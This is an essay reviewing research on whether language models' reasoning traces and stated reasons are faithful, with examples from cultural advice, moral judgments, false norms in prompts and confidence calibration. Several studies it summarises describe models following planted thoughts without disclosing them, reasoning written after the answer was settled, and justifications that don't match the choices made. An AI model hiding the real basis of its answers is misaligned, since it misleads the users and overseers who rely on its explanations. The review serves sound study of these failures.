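Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that planted hints test an explanation's completeness more than its faithfulness. A trace is a short summary of a large computation, so it has to leave things out. A similar defence applies to the shoppers, whose account of the stockings may have been incomplete without being false.

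They took traces that hadn't mentioned a hint and replaced each with three dots. If the answer then changed, the trace must have contributed to the original answer. The answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many tests, and in 60% in one. They also had models answer the same question many times. When the hint came from a professor, the small model Gemma 3 4B mentioned it at least once in 16 attempts about 90% of the time, while two small Llama models stayed below 50%. When the hint was a hidden tag, more attempts barely raised the rate.

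The objection is good, but it helps the host in Jakarta very little because she reads only one answer. A true reason that would have appeared in another attempt doesn't tell her why she got that answer. Many traces also failed the three-dots test, meaning the model gave the same answer without them.

Editing the trace is a more direct way to test whether the written reasons matter. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) calls an answer pre-committed if the model settled on it before starting to reason. To test for this, the researchers removed the reasoning or replaced it with misleading reasoning, then measured how often the answer changed. If the model keeps its answer either way, its written reasons probably came after the decision.

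The opposite can also happen, where a trace controls the answer but the model's explanation leaves this out. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) describes planting a thought in the trace, such as that the model should avoid naming Einstein because pseudo-scientific groups have misused his name. The models tended to follow such thoughts without disclosing them when asked about the omission. Asking a model to explain its advice afterwards therefore can't replace reading the trace.

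### Do moral verdicts come before their reasons?

If models' reasons mostly follow their verdicts, as Haidt's theory holds for people, then more deliberation should change the reasons more than the verdicts. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026) tested five models on 100 moral scenarios with thinking on and off. The models gave a yes-or-no verdict and named the ethical framework behind it, such as utilitarianism.

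| Model | Verdict changed | Framework changed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1% | 9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1% | 10% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6% | 11% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 8% | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 9% | 15% |

This pattern seems to fit what Haidt would predict, but ordinary variation could explain much of it. The framework had six possible values and the verdict only two, so the framework could more easily change by chance. When Madur asked the same question three times in the same mode, the verdict varied in up to 7 of the 100 scenarios and the framework in 4 to 22. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also used only 33 reasoning tokens on average, which left little room for reasoning to change its answer.

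*Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) reports a more telling mismatch, in which some models justified their choices with principles from a higher stage of moral development than the choices themselves reflected. For example, a model might appeal to human dignity to justify the choice that avoids punishment. As with the loan applications, even admirable reasons could have little to do with the decision.

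### False norms in the prompt

A model that follows whatever norm the prompt states will also follow a false one. Arif, Danisman and colleagues (2026), in *The Culture Within*, measured this in Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3.5 27B, using 9,261 everyday situations in 75 countries, including the birthday present in Indonesia. They took the true norms from the Cultural Atlas and wrote a false counterpart for each.

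When the prompt named only the country, the three models' written advice followed the true norm in 58%, 63% and 75% of situations. Adding the true norm raised these rates to between 93% and 96%. Adding the false norm lowered them to 18%, 16% and 43%, which was worse than giving no cultural information.

Naming the country did not help the models detect that the norm was false. When the prompt stated the false norm without a country, Llama still gave the right advice 28% of the time and Gemma 26%. Naming the country lowered both rates by about 10 points and made no difference to Qwen. The models usually presented the false norm as a custom of that country. Only 5–14% of the answers that didn't follow the true norm expressed any doubt.

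The false norm in the prompt often overrode correct knowledge that the models still had. Arif and colleagues picked out situations that Llama and Gemma had answered correctly when given only the country. With the false norm added to the prompt, Llama gave the right advice in only 26% of these situations and Gemma in 18%. When the researchers blocked the models from using the words of the false norm while generating their answers, the figures rose to 89% and 86%.

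How the prompt presented the false norm had a large effect. The figures below show how often the models still gave the right advice in a smaller sample, with the country always named:

| How the prompt presents the false norm | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| As coming from a guide to local customs | 6.5% | 7.5% | 5.0% |
| As a plain statement | 18.0% | 15.2% | 48.0% |
| As hearsay | 30.5% | 45.0% | 86.0% |
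| Followed by the user's own doubt | 43.2% | 59.5% | 91.0% |

Arif and colleagues conclude that models follow a norm because it appears authoritative, not because it is true. The effect of authority is clear, but truth also had some influence, since models were more likely to resist a false norm when they had learned the real one. Deferring to a guidebook is also sensible, because guidebooks are usually right and a user's knowledge of her own town may be more accurate than the Cultural Atlas. But models defer in the same way to a wrong web page with a reputable name.

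Training the models on good advice about each country improved their answers when the prompt contained no norm, but made them even more likely to accept a false one. When the training also included examples that corrected false norms, the models gave the right advice 85–93% of the time despite a false norm in the prompt, including for countries that weren't in the training. They also followed true norms 5 to 7 points less often than before training, so a model trained this way might wrongly contradict an Indonesian who describes her own family's customs.

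### Does thinking help a model reject false information?

The experiments on false norms didn't compare thinking on and off. With thinking on, the model could recall the real custom and notice the conflict, but it could also explain why the false custom makes sense.

The closest comparison is *Thinking in a Crowd* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), which added short pieces of background to 6,828 school science and language questions and tested two small models, Qwen3-8B and Hunyuan-7B, with and without reasoning. In one question, the model has to identify the figure of speech in a sentence, and a misleading piece of background defines a paradox as an exaggeration. This is fairly close to a false norm, since word meanings are conventions.

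| Share correct | Qwen3, off | Qwen3, on | Hunyuan, off | Hunyuan, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No background | 86.4% | 96.2% | 70.1% | 83.1% |
| One misleading snippet | 76.2% | 79.9% | 69.7% | 71.2% |
| Two misleading snippets | 74.9% | 77.0% | 63.6% | 62.5% |
| One helpful and one misleading | 85.8% | 93.0% | 74.4% | 83.3% |

Misleading information removed most of the benefit of thinking. Accuracy started higher with thinking on but fell further. For example, two misleading snippets lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy by 19 points with thinking and 11 without. The researchers conclude that thinking amplifies the harm done by misinformation, but this describes the results less well, because both models remained at least slightly more accurate with thinking in every condition except one, where Hunyuan-7B had two misleading snippets.

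Adding a helpful snippet to the misleading one restored much of that benefit. If norms work the same way, a model that finds two conflicting descriptions of Indonesian gift-giving should gain more from thinking than one that finds a single wrong description. This prediction needs to be tested separately, because the models were small and answered questions with a fixed set of options.

### Does confidence warn of the error?

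A wrong justification would do less harm if the model also reported low confidence in it. A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are right. Researchers often summarise calibration by sorting answers into groups by stated confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy:

calibration error = sum over groups of (share of answers in the group × |accuracy − average confidence|)

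*MSQA* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models' confidence matched their accuracy on 1,064 cultural questions that native speakers wrote in 11 languages, including 186 about social norms and customs. When models reported more than 90% confidence, most were right only 20–50% of the time. The researchers call only GPT-5.2 reasonably calibrated, and even its calibration error was 34 points.

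The test probably makes models look worse than they would in ordinary use. Question writers could try their questions on commercial models first, and reviewers reconsidered any that models kept answering correctly. A model that is well calibrated on ordinary questions will be overconfident on questions chosen for difficulty. Each question has a single verifiable fact as its answer, so the test doesn't measure whether a model is less confident when its advice is doubtful. The confidence results also group all the cultural questions together.

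Models also differ greatly in how often they decline to answer:

| Model | Right | Wrong | No clear answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.9% | 29.6% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 55.1% | 43.2% | 1.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 48.1% | 34.1% | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 39.5% | 21.7% | 38.8% |

Claude Opus 4.7 gave the fewest wrong answers of the four models, but it also gave fewer right answers than its predecessor. That may be preferable for a visitor who can ask a local instead. GPT-5.5 almost never declined to answer, so the fact that it gave an answer is almost no evidence that the answer is right.

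Other research is more favourable to reasoning models. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that stated confidence and the chance of being right had an average correlation of 0.94 in five reasoning models and 0.48 in other models. A model with a high correlation can still be severely overconfident. If it always overstated its chance of being right by 30 percentage points, the correlation would be perfect, and users could rank its answers by confidence but couldn't tell whether to trust any of them. The same paper found that overconfidence grows as questions get harder. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) found reasoning models well calibrated on two older tests but poorly calibrated on three others, including SimpleQA.

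*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) offers a possible explanation in its title. If stated confidence mainly reflects how firmly a model has settled on an answer, then reasoning that reinforces a guess would raise confidence without improving the answer. That would fit the trace about 2005. In the same study, though, whether a model declined to answer gave some indication of whether it would have been right, including in four reasoning models.

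Asking a model the same question several times is another way to look for uncertainty. Zhao, Hooi and Ng had five models answer up to 15 times and took the majority answer. False answers became less common in all five, mostly because the majority answer was more often to decline. But this works only if a model's errors vary between attempts. Arif and colleagues found that models given no country behave much as if they had been given the United States, and a model with a default like that could give the same advice about the present all 15 times.

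The host may learn more by reading the justification than by asking the model how confident it is. She can check the claim "Indonesians open gifts immediately" with one of her guests, whether the model invented it or took it from a web page. "Your guest will enjoy seeing your reaction" gives her much less to check, because it could be true of this guest whatever the custom is.
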